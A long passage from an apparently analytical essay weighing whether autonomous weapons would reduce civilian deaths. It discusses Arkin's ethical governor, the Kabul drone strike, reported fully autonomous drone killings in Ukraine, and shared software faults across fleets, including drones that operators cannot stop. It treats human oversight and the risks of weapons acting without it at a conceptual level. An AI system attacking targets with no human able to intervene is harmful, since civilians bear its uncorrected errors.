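| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

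The figures on reporting are disturbing, but "did not agree" is broader than "would refuse" because it can include people who were undecided. People may also respond to a friend's crime differently from how they say they would.

Self-reports are better evidence that misconduct exists than of how common it is. Some people will hide an offence even on an anonymous form, so 10 percent is probably too low, although a few may have boasted of things they never did. The figure is also a share of people, but a comparison with machines needs a rate of offences. A marine who kicked one man during a whole tour counts the same as one who kicked someone every day. The category also combines breaking doors with beating prisoners and leaves out killing, so the survey can't be used to work out how many civilians soldiers kill.

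The survey does support Arkin's view that anger and grief lead soldiers to mistreat people. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, and those who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. This is a correlation, and heavy combat could produce both the anger and the misconduct.

Some of Arkin's older evidence is weaker. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Because these figures combine witnesses with killers, a single massacre seen by a hundred men would add a hundred to the total. Arkin also repeats S. L. A. Marshall's claim from the Second World War that only 15 percent of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions,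 though 80 percent had the chance. Historians doubt that Marshall had the data for this. If Marshall was right, his claim counts against Arkin's argument, because soldiers' reluctance to kill spares some people, and a machine would not have it.

### Telling a fighter from a civilian

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, has argued that a robot cannot obey the rule against attacking civilians because nobody can write the rule in a form that a robot can use. The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, and relies on the observer's common sense for the rest. A civilian also loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards. A farmer with a rifle may therefore be a lawful target at noon but not at six, and a robot could not determine his status from his appearance on camera.

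Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, makes a related point about surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). Soldiers who surrender are no longer lawful targets, but whether they have surrendered depends on what they intend. People show that intention in many ways, sometimes while still holding a weapon, and some fake it to set an ambush. A machine that recognized only a white flag would kill people who surrendered in other ways.

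In IEEE Spectrum, Arkin grants that recognising targets, and people who are out of the fight, is a profound unsolved problem, but replies that declaring something impossible does not make it so. His argument contains a better reply, which is that machines only have to do better than soldiers, and soldiers also mistake farmers for fighters and shoot people who are trying to surrender. Sharkey's point about the law therefore shows that the task is hard for soldiers and machines alike, but not that machines will always be worse at it.

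Image recognition has improved greatly since Sharkey first made the objection, but a low error rate may still not be enough where fighters are few. Suppose a village has 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and a machine correctly identifies 95 percent of fighters and mistakes only 2 percent of civilians for fighters. It will select 19 fighters and about 20 civilians (0.02 × 980) as targets. On a front line with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, the same machine will select 855 fighters and only 2 civilians, because there are fewer civilians to mistake.

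Arkin proposes limits that fit this calculation. He would use autonomous weapons only for narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea, and only in high-intensity wars between states, where he expects fewer encounters with civilians. They would work alongside soldiers. (Clearing rooms is an odd choice, since civilians shelter in rooms.)

These limits weaken the humanitarian case. Arkin's evidence of misconduct comes from the 2006 survey of troops fighting insurgents in Iraqi towns. He would keep the machines out of that kind of war, so the survey cannot show how many lives they would save in the wars where he would use them. If few civilians are present, the machines would make few fatal mistakes, but so would soldiers, and there would be fewer lives to save. There could still be a benefit, because states also fight each other in cities.

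### A person with the same equipment

Most of Arkin's reasons support giving soldiers better equipment at least as much as they support taking the decision away from them. A person can view the same sensor readings on a screen. Software can combine a hundred reports and leave the choice to an officer, and a robot can record war crimes without being armed. Like a robot, someone steering an armed drone from another continent has no need to shoot in self-defence. The machine's remaining advantages are speed and freedom from anger and scenario fulfilment.

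In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former soldier, describes a mistake he made while commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. After twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

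Ramos concedes that software might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he still wants a person to decide, at least in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks that telling which requires a judgement about intentions that a computer cannot make.

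His story does not prove that. An experienced officer used his judgement, with support that most soldiers never have, and was wrong because every report agreed. A machine with the same reports might have fired too. The story is better evidence for his concession that a machine looking for contradictions could help the person who decides.

Arkin himself suggests ethical advisory systems for soldiers. An army could go further and let Arkin's governor veto a person's order to fire. But this second check adds little if the person and the governor rely on the same false report. If the person is far away, the arrangement also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The risk of jamming gives armies a reason to want full autonomy even if autonomy does nothing for civilians.

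### How the Kabul strike went wrong

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. According to the campaign group CIVIC, they included Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and seven children, the youngest aged two. The strike is a good test of Arkin's argument because the attackers were not under fire, had hours to watch and had excellent sensors, yet they chose the wrong man. Arkin compares autonomous weapons to precision-guided bombs, whose use in cities Human Rights Watch has supported. But the missile in Kabul went where the attackers aimed it, and accurate guidance does not protect people wrongly chosen as targets.

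The mistake began when American forces started following Ahmadi's white Toyota Corolla after it appeared at a site that their intelligence linked to Islamic State, according to SBS's *US admits Kabul drone strike killed civilians in 'tragic mistake'*. A machine would probably have done no better. If its orders had listed the site as hostile, it would have flagged the car, with no way to detect that the driver had an innocent reason to stop.

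As many as six Reaper drones then followed the car for eight hours. Romo (2021) reports that the military also had more than 60 pieces of intelligence pointing to an imminent attack. Over those hours, a team in Qatar made what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls a series of assumptions and read Ahmadi's errands as preparations for a bombing. The New York Times later found that the containers he had loaded into the car held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021).

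Confirmation bias is very close to scenario fulfilment, so Arkin would expect a machine to do better here. It might, but only if its designers avoided the common error of treating related observations as independent. Suppose that the team makes ten observations, each twice as likely if the driver is a bomber as if he is innocent. If the observations are independent, they multiply the odds that he is a bomber by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. If all ten follow from one innocent fact, such as a job that involves carrying things around the city, together they should not do much more than double the odds. Software that still treats them as independent will be as overconfident as the team was.

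A machine would be more likely to fix the communication breakdowns. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said calling the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. If one system received every feed, people would not have to relay doubts about the target from one room to another. Those doubts could still be lost if the system's designers had given it no way to record them.

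The clearest opportunity came two minutes before the strike, when evidence of a child was visible on the video, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The team missed it, and The Washington Times (2021) reports that Said thought it would have been easy to miss. He had weeks to study the recordings, while the team had to decide within hours. Software that examines every frame without fatigue or lapses in attention might well have detected it.

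Noticing the child might still not have saved anyone. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans. If an ethical governor had treated the report of a second bomb as true, it would have weighed the child's life against a disaster of that size at step 5, and a permissive setting would have allowed the launch. A machine's indifference to its own survival would not have helped either, because the team in Qatar was in no danger and was protecting the people at the airport, and the same reason to fire would have applied to a machine with that task.

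The misreading continued after the strike, when officials took a second explosion as proof that the car had carried explosives. A review found that the blast most likely came from the fuel tank, according to DW. Before that finding, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had called the strike "righteous".

Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence, and he warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from such an unusual one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises his findings as narrow, because the methods behind the mistake were not unique to that day. Neither account includes an error rate. This strike became famous because it went badly wrong in a city full of journalists, and nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unexamined. The strike does show that software could have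 helped at several steps without having the power to fire.

### Who sets the rules

An ethical governor restrains a robot only as much as the robot's owner wants. In *The Case Against Robotic Warfare* (2012), a reply to Arkin, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that states would not have sufficient reason to build a robot even if it behaved well in battle. Whoever sends the robot to war also chooses the war and writes the robot's rules. An army that wants to spare civilians can make those rules strict, but another army can buy the same hardware and leave the governor out.

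Arkin's own list of why people kill civilians in war strengthens this objection. Some of the reasons, such as revenge and recklessness, describe a soldier who has lost control. Others describe policy, such as killing civilians to force a population to comply, or because it helps to win the war. Arkin says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But a machine can carry out the policy without thinking that way if someone who does gives it a target list, and it will not refuse as some soldiers would.

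In Arkin's defence, soldiers also follow orders, and software has some advantages when its owner means well. Lawyers can read its rules before a mission, and investigators can replay a decision afterwards if the machine keeps a record. An army that attacks civilians deliberately is unlikely to allow either.

Even a well-meaning owner may fire more often with these machines, because their military benefits, as Arkin lists them, include lower cost, longer endurance and faster engagement. Total harm could then rise even if each attack harmed fewer civilians, just as it could if cheap robotaxis led to more driving. A lower error rate is therefore not enough to establish premise 5.

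### Attacks without a person in control

Reports of fully autonomous attacks on people have begun to appear, though the evidence varies. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but it did not confirm any deaths. In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in choosing targets, in a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut.

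Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* summarises an account that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the drone company Aero Center, gave at an event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. He said ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, searching an assigned area and attacking whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators could not see what the drones saw and could not intervene. The operators later sent piloted drones to look, and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

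That claim comes from a man whose company makes drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. There is no video of the attack, so the evidence for the deaths is bodies found afterwards on a battlefield where other weapons were also killing people. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show that the drones could tell a fighter from a wounded man or one trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy's description, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", sounds more like an artillery barrage than Arkin's robot that holds its fire.

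The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been operating autonomously. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, lists what Ukrainian investigators found:

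- The Russian drones they examined carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's unencrypted memory held images of the terrain, and its code showed what kinds of objects the software was trained to attack.

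The investigators concluded that an operator had sent the drone to a filling station and left the software to choose the exact target there, probably propane tanks.

The deaths are certain, and the absence of radio signals makes remote control unlikely. The account of what the software was meant to detect relies on Ukrainian officials. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the New York Times published no picture of the one that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia identified the modules in the photographs as its own. This confirms which computer the Russians used, but not what target the software selected.

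The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. If so, a malfunction in flight, rather than a wrong choice of target, may have killed these people during a deliberate attack on a filling station in a city. A drone that flew perfectly might have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. But a person did choose the filling station, and anyone could foresee that people would be there.

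The strike does not refute Arkin, because nobody has suggested that the drone had anything like an ethical governor or was meant to spare civilians. It does support Tonkens, because Russia could use a cheap computer and a list of civilian targets to build an autonomous weapon without such restraints. Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia also used fuel pumps and military recruitment centres as test targets, according to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*.

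Ukraine has tested similar systems. Its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, Glavcom reports, but Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said this summer that Ukraine had spent months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. According to La Nación, he said the drones attacked fuel depots and military equipment and harmed no civilians. He was describing his own ministry's weapons, and no independent count of civilian casualties is available.

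No army or manufacturer is known to have published an error rate for fully autonomous weapons, or a human baseline to compare it with. Three people died in the Zaporizhzhia strike, but there is no total number of attacks to compare that figure with. The Ukrainian test used ten drones, but there is no account of everyone they hit. Even if all ten had attacked only lawful targets, and each attack were an independent trial, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent (1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>) at 95 percent confidence.

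More attacks may not produce better figures. A drone that cuts its radio link sends back no video, and it usually destroys its memory when it explodes. Small Wars Journal points out that investigators may then have no operator logs or footage to check whether an attack was lawful. Unless armies record what these weapons' sensors detect and let outsiders examine the recordings, nobody can test Arkin's fourth premise.

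## When one fault makes many machines fail together

An error rate does not show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. A fleet of autonomous weapons that makes 1,000 wrong attacks in a year might make about three a day or all of them in one afternoon. They could all happen together because the weapons would run the same software, so a fault in one would probably exist in all of them. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one fault makes many units fail together.

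An outside event can also make many machines fail together. In 2011, a tsunami more than 40 feet high knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The generators stood in low-lying areas behind 30-foot flood walls, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 or more at once would have been less than one in a billion trillion.

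### A thousand people and a thousand machines

Suppose 1,000 people do a dangerous job, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every day of making an error that kills one person. The average is then 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 death a day. If one person's error doesn't change anyone else's chance of making one, the chance of exactly *k* deaths on a given day is C(1000, *k*) × 0.001<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.999<sup>1000−*k*</sup>, where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 1,000. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 upwards gives the chance of 10 or more deaths in a day, which is about 0.00000011, or 1 in 9 million. Such a day would happen about once every 25,000 years.

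In a second case, 1,000 identical machines replace the people, and they never fail separately. On any day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all fail, and each then kills one person. The average is still one death a day, but the chance of ten or more deaths in a day is now 1 in 1,000, so such a day happens about once every three years. If engineers make the machines ten times safer, the average falls to 0.1 deaths a day and the disaster happens about once every 27 years. That saves nine lives in ten, but a day with ten or more deaths is still about 900 times more likely than with people.

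| Who does the job | Average deaths a day | Chance of ten or more in a day | Deaths on such a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who err independently | 1 | 1 in 9 million | About 10 |
| Machines that all fail together | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same machines, ten times safer | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten times safer, with 1% of the risk shared | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | About 1,000 |
| People who are sometimes misled together | 1.002 | 1 in 10,000 | About 20 |

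The first three rows are extremes. Real machines also have separate faults, such as a worn brake, and a shared fault may affect only the machines that meet its trigger conditions. The fourth row mixes the two kinds of fault. Separate faults account for 99 percent of the risk and almost never kill ten people on one day. The shared fault accounts for the other 1 percent, or 0.001 deaths a day. It kills 1,000 people each time, so its chance of happening on a given day is 0.001/1,000, or 1 in a million. This makes ten or more deaths in a day about nine times as likely as with people. To match people on this measure, engineers would have to cut the shared fault's part of the machines' risk to about 0.1 percent.

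The last row drops the assumption that people always err independently. On one day in 10,000, everyone receives the same false information, which raises each person's chance of a fatal error to 2 percent. The average number of deaths hardly changes, but ten or more deaths become as likely as with the ten-times-safer machines. The factor of 900 therefore depends almost entirely on that assumption. Even so, about 20 people die on such a day, compared with 1,000 when the machines fail together.

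Shared faults are also harder to rule out by counting failures. A thousand machines that work for ten days provide 10,000 machine-days of evidence about separate faults, but only ten days of evidence about a fault that strikes them all on the same day. To be 95 percent confident that such a fault strikes on fewer than one day in 10,000, someone would have to watch for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without seeing it happen. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about its average crash rate, but they cover only a few years, so they are weaker evidence about rare shared faults. Engineers can learn more by looking for likely triggers and testing the software against them, if they think of the right ones.

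### How much harm a failing weapon can do

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it can do when it fails, before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. A driverless car is more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track. A person with a brake pedal may correct a failure sooner, though probably not soon enough at motorway speed. For weapons, he adds the speed of attack, the ammunition carried and the range.

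Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and a fault makes it fire one at a wrong target every ten minutes. It makes three wrong attacks if an operator stops it after half an hour, and eight if nobody can stop it by radio. Fifty drones with the same fault and no radio link could make 400.

Scharre compares weapons that could all have the same fault, such as mistaking a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar. An operator fires the American HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a single-use weapon, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is much more likely to find something it should not hit. A drone with several missiles could do more harm than either, but if an operator had to approve each shot, they could stop the drone after its first mistake.

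Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry a "qualitatively different" degree of risk, even if they fail less often than weapons that people control. He is comparing them with similar weapons that have a human in the loop, not with soldiers acting alone. A soldier out of radio contact can also repeat the same mistake until he runs out of ammunition. Scharre's account of damage potential is therefore a good argument for keeping an operator in the loop, but it does not address Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers. For that comparison, Scharre relies on the separate claim that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

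### The gun at Lohatla

There can be too little time for anyone to correct a fault. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen others at the army's training centre at Lohatla. Lekota (2007), then defence minister, gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, on their manual setting, in which the crew aims at a target on the ground and clamps the barrel. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, which technicians repaired. When the crew fired again, the gun swung left towards the others, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

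*UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban* (Dawes, 2022) repeats Scharre's comparison of an autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the soldier releases the trigger. Dawes argues that the runaway gun is less dangerous than the autonomous weapon because its operator can break the ammunition belt or point the gun somewhere safe. At Lohatla, the crew was beside the gun but had no time to do either.

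In January 2008 a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. It found that a connection had broken between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. If that is right, the gun did not select anyone as a target, so it is a poor example of a robot that decides to kill. Early reports had suspected the software. ITWeb, for example, reported that the army was investigating a possible glitch, and later writers have repeated the suspicion.

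Other details remain in dispute. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the board and the police ruled out negligence, but that Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, was sure there had been some negligence. Young said the evidence suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc. Engelbrecht also reports that the gun fired eight shells in two seconds, while Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) reported hundreds. An opposition party was still demanding the full report when a later minister was in office, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. Officials have explained why the gun turned, but outsiders have had little chance to check why nothing stopped it.

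The inquiry also found signs of a shared weakness. Of the army's 48 guns of this type, ten had sheared pins. Eight of the guns had each fired between 500 and 800 rounds without trouble two days before the accident, so the weakness was not apparent from their recent performance. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. If the army had known about that failure, it could have inspected the pins before anyone died. After the accident, it suspended firing of all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly.

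### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called their accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

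His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In Scharre's summary, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

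Several small faults combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island, unlike the loss of the generators at Fukushima, which was a common-cause failure. A fleet can have both problems, because a combination of faults in one machine may recur in every copy that meets the same conditions. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. It concludes that pairing people with machines would not be enough to prevent unintended harm.

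An "inevitable" accident may still be very rare. If it has a fixed chance of happening each day, it will happen eventually, but that could mean next month or 25,000 years from now. People can also change the rate. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of design checks and testing, and over the next 40 years it lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. Submarines are still complex, so complexity alone does not determine the accident rate.

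Perrow's theory is stronger as a warning about ignorance. If nobody can list all the ways the parts might interact, nobody can calculate how often those interactions will cause an accident. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

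*Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, offers a rival explanation of military accidents. It argues that researchers look too much at what happens once a system is in use and too little at how the military bought its software. American forces usually have contractors write software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design, development and testing. Operators often try it only at the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive, so confusing screens and known faults may remain when it enters service. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of decisions affecting safety came at the concept stage.

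His clearest example is from the last days of the Gulf War in 1991, when a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer had a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer it ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that operators would leave the computer running for so long without a restart. Any Patriot that ran the same software for that long would presumably have lost precision in the same way, so this was a common-cause fault. The specialists already understood the fault, so Perrow's theory was not needed to explain it.

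Ding supports his account with four cases: three sets of accidents and the 2021 Kabul airlift, where developers had worked more closely with users. Because these cases were chosen to examine the role of software, they cannot show what share of all accidents begin with procurement. In one set of accidents, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. According to Scharre, Army investigators never established why one of the missiles hit an F-18, so at least that part of the accident may fit Perrow's account better. The disagreement matters because Perrow thought that people should abandon some systems whose accidents could be catastrophic, while Ding would bring operators into the design earlier and correct the software more often.

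### Waymo's closed lanes and school buses

Waymo can update the software in all its cars, which ought to make shared faults easier to correct than they were at Dhahran. In November 2026 it issued two recalls on the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each apparently covered the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. The other was for cars failing to respond properly to police officers directing traffic by hand.

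Two of the freeway incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to ban Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard". After the ban, Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country.

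Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane cases, so these cases do not appear in its crash statistics. They were still dangerous, because people may be working on foot in a closed lane. We don't know how often human drivers make the same mistake, so the incidents do not show that Waymo is worse than people at avoiding closed lanes.

All 4,488 cars shared the fault, but they had eleven incidents over 40 days rather than all failing on one morning. A car with the fault drives normally until it meets a closed lane it cannot handle, and few cars meet one on any given day. Waymo's fleet is therefore closer to the mixed case than the extreme one. The three cars in the construction zone would have come closest to failing together if they had entered as a group, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes separate occasions. A trigger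 that covers a whole city can affect more cars. For example, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that robotaxis shut down during a San Francisco power cut.

Waymo had already tried to correct the freeway fault. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after they failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, and it resumed freeway trips in the summer. The autumn incidents show that its changes did not cover every kind of closure. An update can reach every car quickly, but it corrects only the faults engineers have understood, and any mistake in it also reaches every car.

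The school-bus problem followed a similar course. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 to find out whether the software update meant to fix this had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update therefore did not end the problem, though it may still have helped, because the fleet has grown and the figure is a count rather than a rate.

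Stopping the cars has worked better than repairing them. Waymo is still looking for a permanent fix for the closed-lane fault, and its cars are staying off freeways in the meantime. It responded faster to the traffic-officer fault, which came to light when a car followed an officer's directions, something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, but the school-bus case is a reason to wait before calling the update a success.

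### People who fail together

Scharre argues that differences between people protect an army against mass failure. His best example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. But because people differ, another officer might have reported an attack.

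Armies also try to make soldiers act alike by teaching the same doctrine, issuing the same rules of engagement and punishing disobedience. If an intelligence agency wrongly lists a school as a barracks, every pilot who gets the list may attack the school in good faith. In Kabul, a whole team misread one man's errands because they all believed he was a bomber.

Training can also spread an error. In March 2003, a Patriot crew in Iraq shot down a British Tornado after the system misidentified it as a missile and the crew accepted the identification. An Army investigation criticised the culture of Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Crews in other batteries had presumably learned the same habit, so they could have made the same mistake.

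People fail together less completely than identical machines, because some soldiers will be tired, sceptical or slow to act on a false order. People also act more slowly than machines, which gives someone a chance to notice the error. That is why the misled workers in the example cause about 20 deaths and not 1,000. Soldiers do differ from machines in these ways, but less than independent people do.

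When machines share a fault, their owner or a regulator can withdraw the whole fleet. Waymo took all its cars off freeways within days, and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash. No army could correct a bad habit in thousands of soldiers that fast. But withdrawing a fleet requires someone to notice the fault and machines that can receive the order to stop. Drones without antennas, like those that Ukrainian investigators examined, cannot receive one in flight. An army that grounded its drones in the middle of a battle might also lose the battle.

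Buying machines from different suppliers would limit the damage from any one fault. If two unrelated programs each ran half of the 1,000 machines, one fault would kill at most 500 people. But disasters would happen about twice as often if each program were as likely to fail as the original. Different programs can also cause harm by reacting to one another. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a large automated sale interacted with other firms' trading programs, and American share prices fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes. Researchers still dispute the causes, but the programs made the fall worse without being identical.

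### Whether a worse tail is more dangerous

Suppose one system kills one person every day and another kills 1,000 people on one day in every 1,000. Counting only those deaths, the two systems have the same expected harm. One reason to fear the second more is that a large disaster causes further harm. For example, a hospital that can treat one casualty a day cannot treat 1,000 at once, so more of the injured die. Those extra deaths are part of the second system's expected harm, so this reason does not depend on any special attitude to risk.

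If the analyst has counted everything, the answer does depend on attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average, so has no preference between the two systems. A risk-averse person gives more weight to a death in a large disaster than to a death on its own. Some governments do this too. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants, for instance, allowed accidents that kill 100 people only a hundredth as often as accidents that kill 10, which in effect counts each death in the larger accident ten times as heavily.

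Over 10,000 days, the ten-times-safer machines would kill about 1,000 people, probably all on one day, while human workers would kill about 10,000, mostly one or two at a time. Rejecting the machines to avoid such a disaster would mean counting each death in it more than ten times as heavily as a death on an ordinary day.

A mayor who kept the human workers to avoid a disaster would find that choice hard to defend to the people at risk. If everyone in a city is equally likely to be a victim, the machines cut each person's chance of being killed by nine tenths. The mayor could answer that residents also care about what happens to everyone else, and that a town may recover from scattered deaths but not from losing most of its people in a day. This is a good answer for a village of 1,200 but a weak one for a city of a million.

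Uncertainty is a better reason for caution. A company can measure its average within a few years, but the probability of a shared disaster may be little more than a guess, as it was for the shuttle. If the true chance of the machines all failing were 1 in 500 a day instead of 1 in 10,000, they would kill two people a day on average, twice as many as the workers, and even a risk-neutral person should reject them.

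The size of the worst case is also uncertain for weapons. Scharre warns that a mass failure during a crisis could cause unintended escalation. A thousand mistaken attacks spread over three years might each be followed by an apology, but the same number in an hour could look like the start of a war, and the other side might retaliate before anyone found the fault.

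## Failures that people would not make and cannot foresee

Engineers can prevent a shared fault more easily if they can guess what will trigger it. Critics of autonomous machines often object that nobody can guess, because the machines are unpredictable, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable. But the word can mean at least three things:

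- The machine fails in cases that a person would find easy.
- Nobody can say in advance which cases it will get wrong.
- The error rate that testers measured does not hold in new conditions.

A machine can have one of these problems without the others. If a recycling plant's sorting machine always mistakes green bottles for brown ones, it makes an error that no worker would make, but the plant can easily plan for it. If a smoke alarm misses one fire in 100 at random, nobody can predict which fire it will miss, but its error rate may be the same in every building. People's error rates can also change with conditions. A doctor who has only worked in Norway may miss a case of malaria in Kenya.

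The argument for replacing a person with a machine assumes that test conditions match the conditions of use, so an error rate that changes with conditions directly undermines it. Mistakes that are merely strange or hard to locate do not change the error rate, so they count against the machine only if strangeness makes a failure worse.

### How new conditions raise the error rate

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, created such a difference on purpose, with funding from the US military. They used software that looks for pedestrians, vehicles, plants and construction in pictures from a drone:

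1. They took 1,000 pictures of a simulated city in clear weather and labelled the objects in them.
2. They trained the software on these pictures, adjusting it until its answers matched the labels as well as possible. Software trained this way relies on whatever separates the objects in those pictures, such as a sharp outline, even if fog would hide it.
3. They tested it on 100 new pictures, also in clear weather. It found 62 percent of the objects, and 75 percent of its reports were correct.
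4. They tested it on three sets of 1,000 pictures with mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. On the worst set it found 14 percent of the objects, and only 16 percent of its reports were correct.

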